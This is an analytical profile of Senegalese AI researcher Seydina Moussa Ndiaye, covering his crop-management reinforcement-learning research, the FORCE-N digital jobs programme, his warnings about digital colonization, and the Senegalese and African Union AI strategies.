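# Seydina Moussa Ndiaye on African AI strategy and UN AI governance

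## His career and his work in digital higher education

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye is a Senegalese computer scientist who teaches and does research at the Université Numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane (UNCHK), Senegal's public digital university. He sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that advised the UN Secretary-General on AI governance from October 2023 until autumn 2024. He has also advised Senegal and the African Union on their AI strategies and has directed FORCE-N, a large programme that prepares young Senegalese for digital jobs.

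Governments and the UN probably consult Ndiaye because he has research training in AI that goes back to the 1990s and some two decades of experience in Senegal's public universities and digital-policy bodies. Much of what follows about his early life comes from his own account in a May 2025 interview with the Senegalese technology magazine Socialnetlink. Conference papers from 1998 support the part about his doctorate.

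### Saint-Louis, Toulouse and Paris

Ndiaye studied mathematics and computer science at Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, in northern Senegal, and then at Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse. AI became his passion at the end of his first degree, in the early 1990s. Fellow Senegalese students in Toulouse did not understand his choice and suggested databases or business computing instead. Encouraged by the career of Rose Dieng-Kuntz, a Senegalese AI researcher at INRIA, the French computer science institute, he went on to do a thesis funded by INRA, the French agricultural research institute.

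The thesis dealt with crop management for winter wheat and rapeseed. Over a season, a farmer has to decide when to sow, how much nitrogen to apply and whether to spray. These choices affect one another, and their results depend on weather that comes later. *Apprentissage par renforcement pour l’optimisation de la conduite de culture du colza*, by Trépos, Lemarié and colleagues, explains that agronomists usually write down a few plans they find sensible and compare them in a crop simulator, which can rank those plans but cannot generate new ones. Ndiaye designed algorithms that search for plans automatically. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program runs through many simulated seasons and learns which decisions work best in which conditions, and genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and recombine the better ones.

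The learning part uses a Markov decision process. The field is in some state s (say, the water and nitrogen in the soil), the farmer makes a decision d, and the field moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, d) and yields a reward r. A policy assigns a decision to every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Someone who knew all the probabilities could find it by working backwards from the harvest, but nobody can write them down for a real crop, so the program has to learn from samples.

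Most learning algorithms of the time assumed a process that never ends. A growing season does end, and the right rule in October may be the wrong one in March. Garçia and Ndiaye (1998), in *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon*, therefore defined versions for problems with a fixed number of stages. In the usual form of such an algorithm, the program keeps a separate estimate Q for each stage h and corrects it after every simulated decision:

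Q_h(s, d) ← Q_h(s, d) + α [ r + max Q_{h+1}(s′, d′) − Q_h(s, d) ]

The maximum is taken over the decisions d′ available at the next stage, and the step size α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The paper compares two algorithms, Q_H-learning and R_H-learning, by approximating their updates with a differential equation. R_H-learning is equivalent to Q_H-learning with a matrix of step sizes instead of a single number, and that matrix is very close to optimal. Experiments confirmed that R_H-learning performs better. Ndiaye and Garcia presented the agricultural side of the work at two other conferences that year, in *Méthodes d'apprentissage pour la conduite de culture* (Ndiaye and Garcia, 1998) and *A simulation-based learning tool to design crop management strategies* (Garcia and Ndiaye, 1998).

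In 2014 Trépos and colleagues used the method on a rapeseed model with three sowing options, two autumn nitrogen doses, herbicide or none, and six spring nitrogen schedules. These options make only 72 fixed plans, but the algorithm chooses each step according to the crop's condition, under weather drawn from 41 climate series for Versailles and Grignon. Their results were preliminary, and they knew of almost no one else who had applied this kind of optimisation to crop plans since about 2001.

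After his thesis, Ndiaye took a postdoctoral post at INRA in Bordeaux, where he worked on an AI system to manage a stock of barley grain. He then joined start-ups in Paris. At one, he helped design a software guide that inferred a user's interests and rearranged a website or CD-ROM to match. At another, which Dassault Systèmes later bought, he worked on AI for industry. He returned to Senegal in 2006.

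### The digital university and his public roles

According to eLearning Africa's *Seydina Ndiaye*, a speaker's biography from about 2023, Ndiaye spent about ten years at Gaston Berger University and also ran software ventures for over a decade. During this period he joined the steering committee that set up the Université Virtuelle du Sénégal (UVS), which later became UNCHK.

President Macky Sall's government wanted the new university to relieve the crowded campuses. Its creation was one of eleven presidential decisions on higher education in August 2013, as SenePlus' *UNIVERSITE VIRTUELLE DU SENEGAL PLUS DE 3 ANS APRES SA CREATION* recounts, and a decree of 23 September established it. *Rapport d’évaluation institutionnelle externe en vue de l’habilitation UVS* (2024), from ANAQ-Sup, the national quality authority for higher education, describes it as Senegal's first public digital university.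 Students learn online and go to regional centres, the *espaces numériques ouverts*, for activities that have to happen in person. SenePlus reported that malfunctions soon disappointed the early hopes. Records show that Ndiaye sat on the committee, but not what he contributed to the design.

Three biographies, by eLearning Africa, by the Brussels think tank CERRE in CERRE's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (about 2024), and by a Chinese university in Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026), allow a rough dating of his other posts:

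- President of the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence (ASIA), which had about sixty members in Senegal and the diaspora: from 2023 at the latest, and still in July 2026.
- Expert for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body that brings governments and specialists together: by about 2024, and still in July 2026.
- Director of ALIVE, a UNCHK research group on ethical AI policies and systems: by July 2026.
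- Director of FORCE-N: by about 2023, and still in May 2025. Fudan University leaves this post out, so he may have given it up.
- Member of the National Digital Council and the board of SENUM SA, the state's digital company, by about 2023, and of the National Cryptology Commission by about 2024.

He has also steered the digital transformation of higher education for the ministry, work that included coordinating the purchase of the TAOUEY supercomputer.

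### FORCE-N

Ndiaye's work includes FORCE-N, a programme that UNCHK and the Mastercard Foundation, a private philanthropic organisation, launched in November 2021. He told Socialnetlink that it aims for at least 70,000 jobs in digital occupations within six years, with women holding at least 70% of them. Mastercard Foundation's *FORCE-N* lists a $35 million commitment from the foundation. That is $500 per targeted job in a programme that also equips schools, which is enough for training and introductions but hardly enough to create a post.

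FORCE-N is free to participants. Staff first help each young person work out a personal and professional plan, using personality tests, a computer skills test, fact sheets on occupations and webinars with people who work in them. Online modules and an in-person bootcamp cover soft skills. The participant then takes a certificate for the chosen occupation. Companies help design some of these certificates, and others are international. Mentors guide groups through practical projects. A placement team helps with CVs and interviews and passes on vacancies. When a woman is hired, FORCE-N offers to pay half her salary for six months. Participants who would rather start a business get a certificate in digital entrepreneurship, a place in an incubator, access to workshops for building prototypes, and a chance at seed money.

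A separate strand for schools offers lessons on the topics pupils find hardest and courses in coding, robotics and AI in every region. It also provides a laptop with an internet key to pupils in the last two years of the two science streams that are losing the most students.

By the end of 2024, Ndiaye told the magazine, the programme had found work for 23,599 young people or improved the work they had. That was a third of the target, with a little over half of the six years gone. He expected the pace to pick up now that everything was running. To meet the target, it would have had to rise from about 620 people a month to over 1,350. The deadline is unclear, since FORCE-N elsewhere gives the programme's length as five years, 2022 to 2026, and on that schedule the pace would have had to triple.

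The larger problem is that the figure combines people who found a first job with people who already had one and now do it better. Only the first outcome resembles a new job, and Ndiaye did not say how many people were in each group. "Digital" can also cover many kinds of work. *1,200 Delivery Drivers Trained in Dakar as Force-N Sénégal Advances Digital Skills* (Tech Africa News, 2025) reports that the programme finished a first phase of training for delivery drivers and couriers in October 2025. The training may well have helped them, but if FORCE-N counts a courier with better digital skills as an improved digital job, the total is weaker evidence about Senegal's technology sector than it seems.

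Other counts do not settle the matter. The Mastercard Foundation gives an undated count of 3,961 jobs created or improved. *Senegal's Force-N Program Launches Steering Committee to Boost Digital Jobs* (Njoya, 2025) reported seven start-ups, against a target of 1,000, and 13,554 young people connected to job opportunities. It called the results "modest". The number of young people is hard to reconcile with Ndiaye's figure, because it is little more than half of what he had given for seven months earlier, even though a connection to an opportunity is a looser outcome than a job. Njoya may have used old data, since the foundation's undated page also lists seven start-ups. FORCE-N's own undated counter, in *Support for professional integration*, shows 37,697 people put in touch for a job and 279 start-ups.

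In October 2026, a FORCE-N official, Ousmane Gaye, announced at a job fair in Dakar that the programme had gone well past its goal of 70,000 jobs. Sow pointed out in *Connect Emploi* that he gave no detailed figures. The claim may be true, but it needs a breakdown, because it would mean that the programme roughly tripled Ndiaye's total in under two years. It also seems high against the training target of 80,000 young people reported by Tech Africa News (2025), since 70,000 jobs would mean work for seven in every eight trainees, unless many of the jobs went to people outside the courses. None of these tallies gives the share of women.

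No outside evaluation of FORCE-N appears to have been published. The nearest thing is a steering committee of ministries and partners, which first met in July 2025, well over three years after the launch.

### His argument about AI teaching and research

Ndiaye thinks Africa can hardly avoid depending on the big technology powers but can greatly reduce that dependence, and he puts a good part of the blame on universities. He told Socialnetlink that AI courses cover a narrow part of the field, usually the latest trend, and skip the foundations, so graduates can understand and apply machine-learning methods but are not equipped to invent new approaches. He also complained that academics treat research as a personal affair, with each looking for students to help with his or her own project. His third complaint was that universities keep apart from companies, whereas close ties between the two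 helped the leading powers reach their position.

Ndiaye proposes teaching the basics of AI, not only machine learning, from the first year of university or even in secondary school. He notes that China starts in primary school. He also wants to build large multidisciplinary teams that can take a problem from theory to a working system, and to open universities to the private sector, with the state providing money and suitable rules.

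Ndiaye's argument is weakest on causes. He attributes the dominance of the technology powers to their ability to invent new approaches, but in the same interview he says African states must still provide infrastructure, public data and cheap internet access. A graduate who could devise a new kind of model would still need computers to train it on. FORCE-N, the biggest teaching effort he has led, mostly offers practical certificates for particular occupations. That is reasonable for a jobs programme, but it will mainly produce skilled users, and he thinks universities already produce too many of them. Its AI courses for school pupils are closer to what he recommends.

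One check on how well the diagnosis fits Senegal's universities comes from Ndiaye's own, UNCHK. *Rapport d’évaluation externe du Master en Modélisation et Calcul Scientifique* (Diakhaby, Sow and colleagues, 2025) assesses its master's degree in modelling and scientific computing for the national quality authority. The degree is not in AI, but it teaches modelling, numerical analysis and simulation, which underlie much of AI. So UNCHK teaches some of the foundations of AI, at least at master's level.

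The evaluators partly agree with him about companies. UNCHK has internship agreements, job-search workshops and working professionals among its teachers, but these university-wide efforts had no notable effect on this degree. The evaluators also found, though he does not mention it, that there are few permanent teachers and that they spend too much time on administration. The students' main complaint was how long the degree takes, especially the supervision. Multidisciplinary teams and first-year AI courses would draw on the same few teachers. The evidence is thin because the team spent one day on site, met two students and could not get into the teaching platform, but it suggests that staff time may be as tight a constraint as academic habits.

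Maïssa Mbaye, who heads Senegal's association of computer science researchers, shares the worry about dependence but would start with doctoral training, because doctoral students are the ones with time for advanced research. He warned in October 2026 that without its own experts, the country would take the full force of AI with no means of defending itself (allAfrica, *Un chercheur alerte sur le risque de 'subir de plein fouet l'IA'*, 2026). The two proposals are compatible, but a country short of teachers may have to choose which to fund first, and more doctorates would at least produce people to teach the first-year courses.

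The same week, UNCHK presented a report on how people use generative AI in Senegalese higher education. Ndiaye holds a post at the university, but there is no evidence that he worked on the report, and allAfrica's press account, *IA générative* (2026), does not name him. The account is mostly about a panel held alongside the presentation, where the legal scholar Abdoullah Cissé, who chairs the committee reforming Senegal's school curricula, gave his own views. He argued that a teacher who claims not to use AI should no longer teach, that universities should encourage use before they regulate it, and that oral examinations should become central so that students must explain how they reached their results. He would not mind a student writing a thesis in a day with AI, provided the student could show command of the arguments. Cissé fears that Africans will use these tools too little, while Ndiaye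 worries about graduates who can do nothing except use them.

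## Digital colonization and the benefits he expects from AI

Ndiaye's worry about graduates who can only use AI is part of a larger worry about who will control the AI that Africans rely on. He put it most sharply in January 2024, three months after the Advisory Body began its work, when he said in a UN News interview that the biggest threat to the continent was "colonization". The phrase "digital colonization" appears only in the interview's headline, *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*.

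### What he means by colonization

Ndiaye fears digital colonization, in which large multinationals impose their AI systems across Africa and leave no room for local ones. Heavy reliance on imported AI would not qualify if countries could still change suppliers and local companies could still build their own systems.

The academic idea is broader than Ndiaye's. Media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the concept of data colonialism to describe how companies turn everyday life into data they can profit from, which they think also happens to people in rich countries. Other scholars use "digital colonialism" for the power that American companies hold over software, hardware and networks in poorer countries. That is closer to Ndiaye's meaning, but he does not draw on either theory in the interview. He mainly claims that African products are shut out of African markets, which is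 easier to check.

### The premises

Ndiaye's argument has four premises, and he gives no figures for any of them. Two are claims about the present, that foreign companies own most African data and that most African AI experts work abroad. The other two, about imposed systems and human testing, describe what might happen.

Ndiaye predicts that multinationals will shut out local products, and AI is certainly concentrated. *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), the Socialnetlink magazine issue that carries his interview, cites UN trade figures showing that the United States and China hold 60% of patents in the field. But the same issue profiles several Senegalese ventures, including Jàngat.ai, which builds AI tools for organisations, and Andakia, whose assistant AWA is meant to speak its users' own languages. So local products still had some room in Senegal in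 2025, though it is hard to tell how much, because a list of start-ups doesn't show their market share.

Ndiaye claims that multinationals with infrastructure outside Africa own most of the data the continent generates. This is plausible for what people produce on foreign apps and social networks, but "most" depends on which data is counted. Ownership, storage and control can also be separate, since a company can keep data on a server in Dakar and still decide alone who uses it. Senegal's government aims to host all its sensitive data at home by 2034, which suggests that some of it is elsewhere now. At a February 2026 roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Ambassador Philip Thigo similarly complained about systems that extract African data and concentrate the value outside the continent. His remarks show that the diagnosis has support among African officials,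 but they do not measure how much of the data multinationals own.

Ndiaye also said that most African AI experts work outside the continent, which he called a loss of talent. Some do come back, although individual cases can't confirm or refute his claim about most experts. Ndiaye returned in 2006, and Moustapha Cissé, an AI scientist who had worked at Google, co-founded the health company KERA in Dakar in 2023.

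The claims about data and talent could explain how foreign companies would shut out local solutions. A company that already has the users' data and can hire the best engineers improves its product faster than a local rival, and the better product attracts more users and more data. Ndiaye does not spell this out, but without something like it, he has not explained why the size of foreign companies would leave no room for local solutions.

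### Human trials and annotation workers

The last premise is that weak regulation could turn Africa into a testing ground. Ndiaye told UN News that people might test chips or biotechnology combined with AI on Africans, possibly without anyone knowing. He repeated the warning on 18 March 2025 in a keynote at a Bank Windhoek event in Namibia. NBC Namibia reported him saying that scientists who need to test such combinations "can come here" if the rules are not right. Two months later, in Socialnetlink, he added nanotechnology to the list.

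He is describing what could happen, and he names no such trial. The history of drug testing gives the fear some basis. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria, and families later sued, saying they had not given informed consent. But that dispute was about medical research, and the obvious protection would be stronger ethics committees and trial rules, whether or not a treatment involves AI.

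Other African specialists use the phrase "testing ground" more loosely. In Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026), the consultant Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, who contributed to Guinea's AI strategy, contrasts being a testing ground with being a builder. Ndiaye Dia, a different person from Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, founded the Institut des algorithmes du Sénégal and co-founded Jàngat.ai. He says in allAfrica's *Un spécialiste alerte sur une Afrique présente dans les usages* (2026) that Africa already serves AI as a testing ground, a supplier of data and a market, while others decide how the systems work and what they are for. Both men are talking about Africa's place in the AI economy, so their comments add little support to the scenario of secret human trials.

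Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that some companies had already exploited African data annotators, who label images or text so that a model can learn from them. He named no company or country. The best-known case is probably in Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid workers there less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

This is good evidence that the AI industry has treated some African workers badly, but weaker evidence for colonization in Ndiaye's sense, since low pay for annotators does not stop anyone from building a local product. African AI companies will need annotators too, and they could also underpay them. Better wages, contracts and psychological care would help these workers more directly than changing who owns the data.

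### How Africa can lose data and still lack it

In Windhoek, Ndiaye said that Africans do not own much of the data that goes into AI. He also said that Africa has no "culture of data" and that poor availability of data holds AI back. The two claims probably concern different data, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Foreign platforms collect clicks, messages and locations. A Senegalese team that wants to help farmers or doctors needs harvest records and patient files, which often do not exist in usable form.

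A crop forecasting model learns from satellite images of fields, each paired with the quantity the farmer harvested there. Satellites can photograph every field in Senegal, but someone on the ground has to record the harvests. One project tried to predict Senegalese yields cheaply from satellite images. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, its main difficulty was a lack of surveys reporting actual yields.

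So the data shortage has causes other than foreign platforms. If those platforms handed back every click they had collected in Senegal, this project would still have had no harvest figures. Language is the main exception, since the messages that people write in Wolof on foreign apps would be useful to a Senegalese developer. Ndiaye points to some of the other causes. In Expertise France's *AI has the most benefit in the complex environment of developing economies*, a joint interview from March 2024, he said that most data are expensive to acquire, store and process. In a 2025 interview with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a platform for public servants, he added that African countries are only beginning to write the laws they need to manage health data.

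### The benefits

Ndiaye is more hopeful about AI than the word "colonization" suggests. He expects it to help most in agriculture and health, and also mentions education and culture.

Ndiaye told Rutkowska that AI can raise crop yields and detect plant diseases. He considers the technology mature, with the methods from his doctorate still relevant, but thinks political will and coordination are missing. His example is a Senegalese project that maps rice crops and estimates their yields.

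He co-wrote a paper on the mapping half of that problem, and its results make the technology look less ready. Drame, Ndiaye and Lo (2025), in *Agricultural and Land Management Using AI*, tried two methods on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. A support vector machine looked for the boundary that best separates rice from everything else, and DeepLab V3+, a deep-learning model, labeled each pixel by taking its surroundings into account. DeepLab did better, but the researchers called both methods' results promising though still very low.

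Such errors carry over into any harvest estimate, which is the area planted multiplied by the yield per hectare. If a map overstates the rice area by 20%, the estimate will be 20% too high even if the yield figure is correct. Political will would not fix these errors, but it could bring funding for field surveys that would help.

Foreign organisations are working on the same problem. According to CGIAR's *Leveraging Satellite Technology in Senegal’s Rice Regions*, the International Rice Research Institute and the company sarmap have piloted a system in Senegal that combines satellite data with ground information and a crop growth model. They began developing it in 2011, with Swiss aid, for rice-growing areas in Asia. The pilot supports Ndiaye's view that proven tools exist and that countries can adapt them, but this tool came from abroad.

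In health, he hopes that AI can make up for the shortage of staff. He told Expertise France that KERA shortens appointments and helps with a first diagnosis by collecting information from patients before they see a doctor, but he did not say how much time it saves. In its *Summary of Collaboration or Co-Development Project* (2023), the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm, describes a broader product that combines health records, laboratory results and pharmacy data. In June 2025 the IFC proposed to invest up to $10 million in the company, according to Launch Base Africa's *Ex-Google, AXA and MTN Execs Land $10M from IFC* (2025). The proposal shows that the IFC has confidence in KERA, but it is not evidence that patients get better care.

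KERA is also hard to classify as either foreign or local. It is based in Dakar, but a founder came from Google and much of its capital may come from Washington. Moustapha Cissé said in IFC's *Interview with Moustapha Cissé* (2024) that the company's privacy rules follow European standards. KERA still counts as a local solution by Ndiaye's definition, and foreign involvement seems to have helped make it possible.

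Ndiaye told Rutkowska that AI can tailor lessons to each learner and support lifelong learning, but he gave no example. He told UN News that African cultural identity has not become established across the world and that AI could help make it better known and valued, but he did not explain how.

Of these benefits, presenting African cultures probably depends most on local data. A diagnostic tool from abroad may work reasonably well in Dakar, but a model trained on little writing by Africans is unlikely to present their cultures well. AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists unreliable models built on Western data among the main risks for the continent. Senegal's president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, made the same point in September 2026, as Koussa reports in *Ces machines ne sont pas neutres. Elles ont été nourries ailleurs*.

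Ndiaye does not think AI can do all this alone. He told Expertise France that it can speed up some development work, but that public management and the economy matter too. He also complained that most AI projects for development go into agriculture, health and education, the sectors he usually talks about himself, because those sectors pay best.

### Regulation and AI agents

Ndiaye warns African governments against copying foreign AI laws. He told Socialnetlink that lawmakers should first understand the technology and the local companies working with it, because strict rules borrowed from elsewhere could hold back local innovation. But he also wants a continent-wide framework very quickly, to ensure that AI products developed or deployed in Africa have been properly validated.

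The two positions are compatible if the framework covers only testing. Without adopting a general law on AI, a government can require evidence that a medical chatbot works before hospitals use it. Ndiaye thinks AI agents, which can act on their surroundings with greater autonomy, make the framework more urgent. He also expects validation against international standards to help African companies sell abroad, so that their products are not "only usable by Africans".

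He leaves difficult questions open, such as who would do the testing and who would pay for it. A multinational can spread the cost of validation over millions of customers, while a start-up in Dakar may have a few hundred. A badly designed scheme could therefore shut out the local products he wants to protect. Public money for testing, or lighter rules for low-risk products, would reduce the problem.

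His concerns about agents are their reliability and the safety of users. He does not mention human extinction or AI escaping human control in his interviews with UN News, Expertise France, Socialnetlink and Rutkowska, or in press accounts of his Windhoek speech, though he may have discussed these risks elsewhere. He is not among the prominent signatories displayed by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international limits on dangerous AI, but more than 300 people have signed it, and not signing would be poor evidence of his views. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, has a section on risks, but the body's members endorsed the report in general and not on every point, so that section cannot be taken as his own view.

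Loss of human control over AI has come up in African debates. A risk profile in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) lists it, though under malicious use, next to militarisation. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on agents and the risk of losing human control, which UNRIC, a UN information centre, lists among its resources. If Ndiaye still thinks that agents make validation urgent, he will probably have to say whether it should also cover this risk.

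### Objections

Foreign AI is cheap and useful now, and many Africans would lose by waiting for a local version. Ismaïla Camara made a similar argument in the same Socialnetlink issue's editorial, calling the Chinese company DeepSeek a godsend for Senegal and Africa. He contrasted the $5.6 million cost of its model with $100 million for its American competitor. The lower figure covers only the final training run, but the model is open, so a Senegalese developer can build on it without paying any of its development costs.

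Ndiaye largely agrees. He cites DeepSeek as proof that useful AI does not require hundreds of billions of dollars, and he recommends adapting open models. His complaint therefore applies best to hosted services. A company that downloads an open model can run it on its own machines and keep its customers' data. If it uses a hosted service, the data go to the provider, who can raise the price or cut off access. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* discusses when governments should be able to suspend a model already in use, and argues that this question gives new force to the debate on AI sovereignty. The cheap-access objection is strong for open models and weaker for hosted ones, although a company without its own computers may have little choice but to use a hosted one.

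Abdoullah Cissé, the legal scholar who wants universities to encourage AI before regulating it, objects to the emphasis on danger. In allAfrica's *Au-delà des craintes, un universitaire sénégalais insiste sur les opportunités* (2026), he says that people who talk about the risks often do not know the tools well and so miss what they offer. He argues that Africa has no right to "miss this train again" and that laws should follow practice, because how people use AI will show what the rules need to cover.

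Cissé did not mention Ndiaye, and his description fits Ndiaye poorly, because Ndiaye knows the tools and talks at length about their benefits. Both think early, heavy regulation would be a mistake, but they disagree about products that could hurt people. Learning from practice is sensible when a student uses AI for an essay, but much less so when a clinic uses it for a diagnosis, because a mistake could injure a patient.

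Some of Cissé's evidence is also weak. He cited a simulation in which AI let Morocco make two centuries of progress in 15 years, a result that depends entirely on assumptions he did not give. And he said that errors and hallucinations mainly affect free or cheap models. If he is right, that weakens the argument based on cheap access, because people who can afford only free tools would get the worst answers.

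I find the objection that comes out of Ndiaye's own remarks harder to answer.

He told Socialnetlink that African governments are slow to carry out their AI strategies and that local communities, and sometimes companies, are ahead of the state. Together with the lack of a data culture, this suggests that many local products would struggle even if multinationals didn't obstruct them. Ndiaye could reply that local weaknesses and multinationals are both real obstacles and make each other worse. But then limiting foreign companies would achieve little until governments acted, and he does not want to keep those companies out. In Windhoek, according to NBC Namibia, he urged policymakers to join global discussions on AI partly so that big technology companies would help Africa.

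On 29 October 2026, the Senegalese government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub, which is meant to speed up the development and use of AI in several essential sectors, according to Xalima's *Le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes* (2026). Ndiaye's warning will look stronger if the hub mostly distributes systems from abroad. If Senegalese teams instead build much of what it distributes and keep control of the data, foreign money will have helped local products develop.

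## AI sovereignty and the strategies of Senegal and the African Union

Ndiaye's idea of sovereignty is close to building systems locally and keeping control of the data. In his 2025 interview with Rutkowska, he said that African countries must set their own priorities and projects "instead of relying on external solutions", and that the first step is "building our own AI". AI sovereignty in this sense is the ability to decide what AI is for and to build or adapt systems for those purposes. He does not ask for self-sufficiency, which would mean making everything at home, including chips and large models.

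In slides for its new digital plan, the Government of Senegal (2025) defined digital sovereignty as taking control of the country's infrastructure, data and technology. Its proposals included local operating systems and the assembly of computers and smartphones in Senegal.

### Building and adapting

Ndiaye wants Africa to build its own AI, but he told Rutkowska that training a generative model from scratch takes too much money, computing power and data. He thinks it is more practical to add African data to an open model, which should also reduce bias. He also told Socialnetlink that African states should not try to compete with the technology giants in the short or medium term.

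Some arithmetic shows why he makes the distinction. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it learns from. Senegal's supercomputer, TAOUEY, can perform about 320 trillion operations a second, according to Ecofin Agency (2019). Suppose it sustains 100 trillion in practice. Continuing the training of an open model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of Wolof would then take about 12 hours. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Repeating that training would keep TAOUEY busy for about a thousand years. Both estimates are rough, because memory and software also matter, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

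The positions are consistent if "our own AI" means systems that Africans design for their own purposes, using their own data, on top of a model that someone else trained. They are less consistent if "instead of relying on external solutions" is meant literally. Nobody can take back a model that a Senegalese company has already downloaded, but its foreign developer chose the original training data and decides whether to publish the next version. Ndiaye's partial answer is that Africa should invest over the long term in research on kinds of AI that need less data and computing power. That research might fail, and he gives no budget or timetable for it.

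Ndiaye directs his advice against competing mainly at states, but he wants African companies to be "very daring" and to offer solutions to the whole world while staying rooted in their local markets. They could do this by adapting open models or working with researchers on something new.

### Why storing data at home is not enough

Ndiaye wants a continental legal framework to ensure that data collected in Africa stays there. But he told Rutkowska that data sovereignty also means using the data to build African solutions. Hospital records stored in Dakar, for example, are safer from foreign companies than records stored abroad, but they can't help patients until someone can find them, get permission to use them and train a model on them.

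Senegal's experience supports him. According to government slides from 2025, the state had invested more than 100 billion CFA francs (about €150 million) in data centres but largely underused them. Ministries meanwhile tended to set up their own small data centres, and the Ministry of Justice alone had spent 150 million francs on small servers. The slides also described the data centre of the state digital company, SENUM SA, as in critical condition, including its storage capacity, so some of the empty space may not have been usable.

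Others shared part of this view at a Nairobi summit in May 2025, where Ndiaye spoke on a panel about sovereignty. BusinessDay reported that the panel's speakers saw digital sovereignty as more than control of data. Leaders from Google and Meta also took part in the summit, and their companies have an obvious interest in a definition that puts less weight on where data is stored.

Ndiaye also argues that no single country can stand up to the big technology companies. Socialnetlink noted that Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were each worth over $3 trillion on the stock market, about as much as the whole continent produces in a year. The comparison suggests how little bargaining power one small economy has, although market value and annual output measure different things. A company could leave Senegal at little cost, but leaving all of Africa would be expensive. Countries that share data and computers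 can also build things that none of them could afford alone.

Ndiaye does not address how a national rule that keeps data inside Senegal could stop Senegalese researchers from pooling it with colleagues in Ghana. Health records, which are among the most useful data for AI, would presumably fall under the government's plan to host all sensitive data in Senegal. A continental framework would therefore have to loosen some national restrictions as well as tighten the rules on sending data outside Africa.

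### Senegal's AI and data strategies

Senegal's digital ministry published a national AI strategy in 2023, with a horizon of 2028. The OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026) lists its four objectives:

- make AI a catalyst for the Plan Sénégal Émergent, the development plan of the president at the time, Macky Sall;
- use AI to improve living conditions;
- promote West African solidarity and make Senegal an example in the region;
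- make AI ethical and trustworthy, and preserve national sovereignty.

The strategy's 52 actions fall under six orientations, which cover skills, moving research from laboratories to the market, a national cluster of AI organisations, a West African hub, public awareness, and trust. The government wanted to train about 90,000 people in data science and AI by 2028. It also planned a research and training institute, an AI governance body, a national ethics committee, and public funding for research and start-ups.

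The data strategy came out of the same year's work and aims to make data a driver of growth, inclusion and innovation by 2028. The Government of Senegal's *Résumé de la Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal* divides 59 measures among regulation (8), infrastructure (9), uses of data (25) and skills (17). The measures include a data law covering Senegalese people's data held by the American technology giants, and a data authority with financial autonomy. The summary lists a responsible body for most measures but no cost for any of them.

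One measure is to train a million young people for data-related jobs, more than ten times the AI strategy's figure. The two targets cover different skills, but the gap is still hard to explain because the same ministry oversaw both documents in the same year.

Foreign partners helped with both Senegal's AI strategy and its data strategy. Mathieu Bécue, an attaché at the French embassy in Dakar, told Socialnetlink that Expertise France, the French technical cooperation agency, was heavily involved in preparing the AI strategy. BMZ Digital.Global's *Launch of the Senegalese data strategy* credits the help of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, and the German agency GIZ, with support from Germany and the European Commission.

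Ndiaye's part in these documents is unclear. Biographical sources describe him as an adviser on the AI strategy, but that description does not show which of the 52 actions he proposed or supported. About thirty experts worked on the data strategy for six months, but the government's summary does not name them, so it does not show whether he took part.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. Socialnetlink dates it to 2019, but the adoption date is in the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024). The strategy has five areas and 15 recommendations. Fourteen of them fall within a single area:

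| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Maximising benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as farming, health and education; adoption by companies; support for start-ups |
| Building capacity | Data and computing platforms; skills; research and innovation |
| Minimising risks | Equality and inclusion; safety and security |
| Investment | Public investment; private investment |
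| Cooperation | Cooperation within Africa; African participation in global AI governance; partnerships with the rest of the world |

The other recommendation, on governance and regulation, applies to all five areas. This breakdown comes from the strategy's diagram. A numbered list in the same document also has fifteen recommendations, but it merges the two kinds of investment and adds one on reliable information and media literacy.

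In early 2024, AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, released the white paper, which focuses on regulation and responsible adoption. The African Union Commission led the later strategy, a separate document that is broader and has the ministers' formal approval. Ndiaye listed the two separately when he spoke to Socialnetlink, along with Smart Africa's AI blueprint.

Fudan University calls him a "core expert" in the drafting of both the white paper and the strategy. In January 2024, UN News described him as an expert to the African Union in drafting the strategy. He is not among the dozens of people named in the strategy's acknowledgements, which also mention unnamed experts from member states. He may be one of those experts, or most of his work may have gone into the white paper. The evidence supports calling him a contributor, but it would be wrong to treat the strategy as a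 statement of his own views.

### Do the strategies stay on paper?

Ndiaye's main criticism is that many African AI strategies "remain documents without real implementation". He told Socialnetlink that more than twenty African countries had written a strategy by May 2025, often without even a precise framework for carrying it out. He told Rutkowska that every country needs an institution with a clear mandate to implement its strategy, secure funding and coordinate the ministries.

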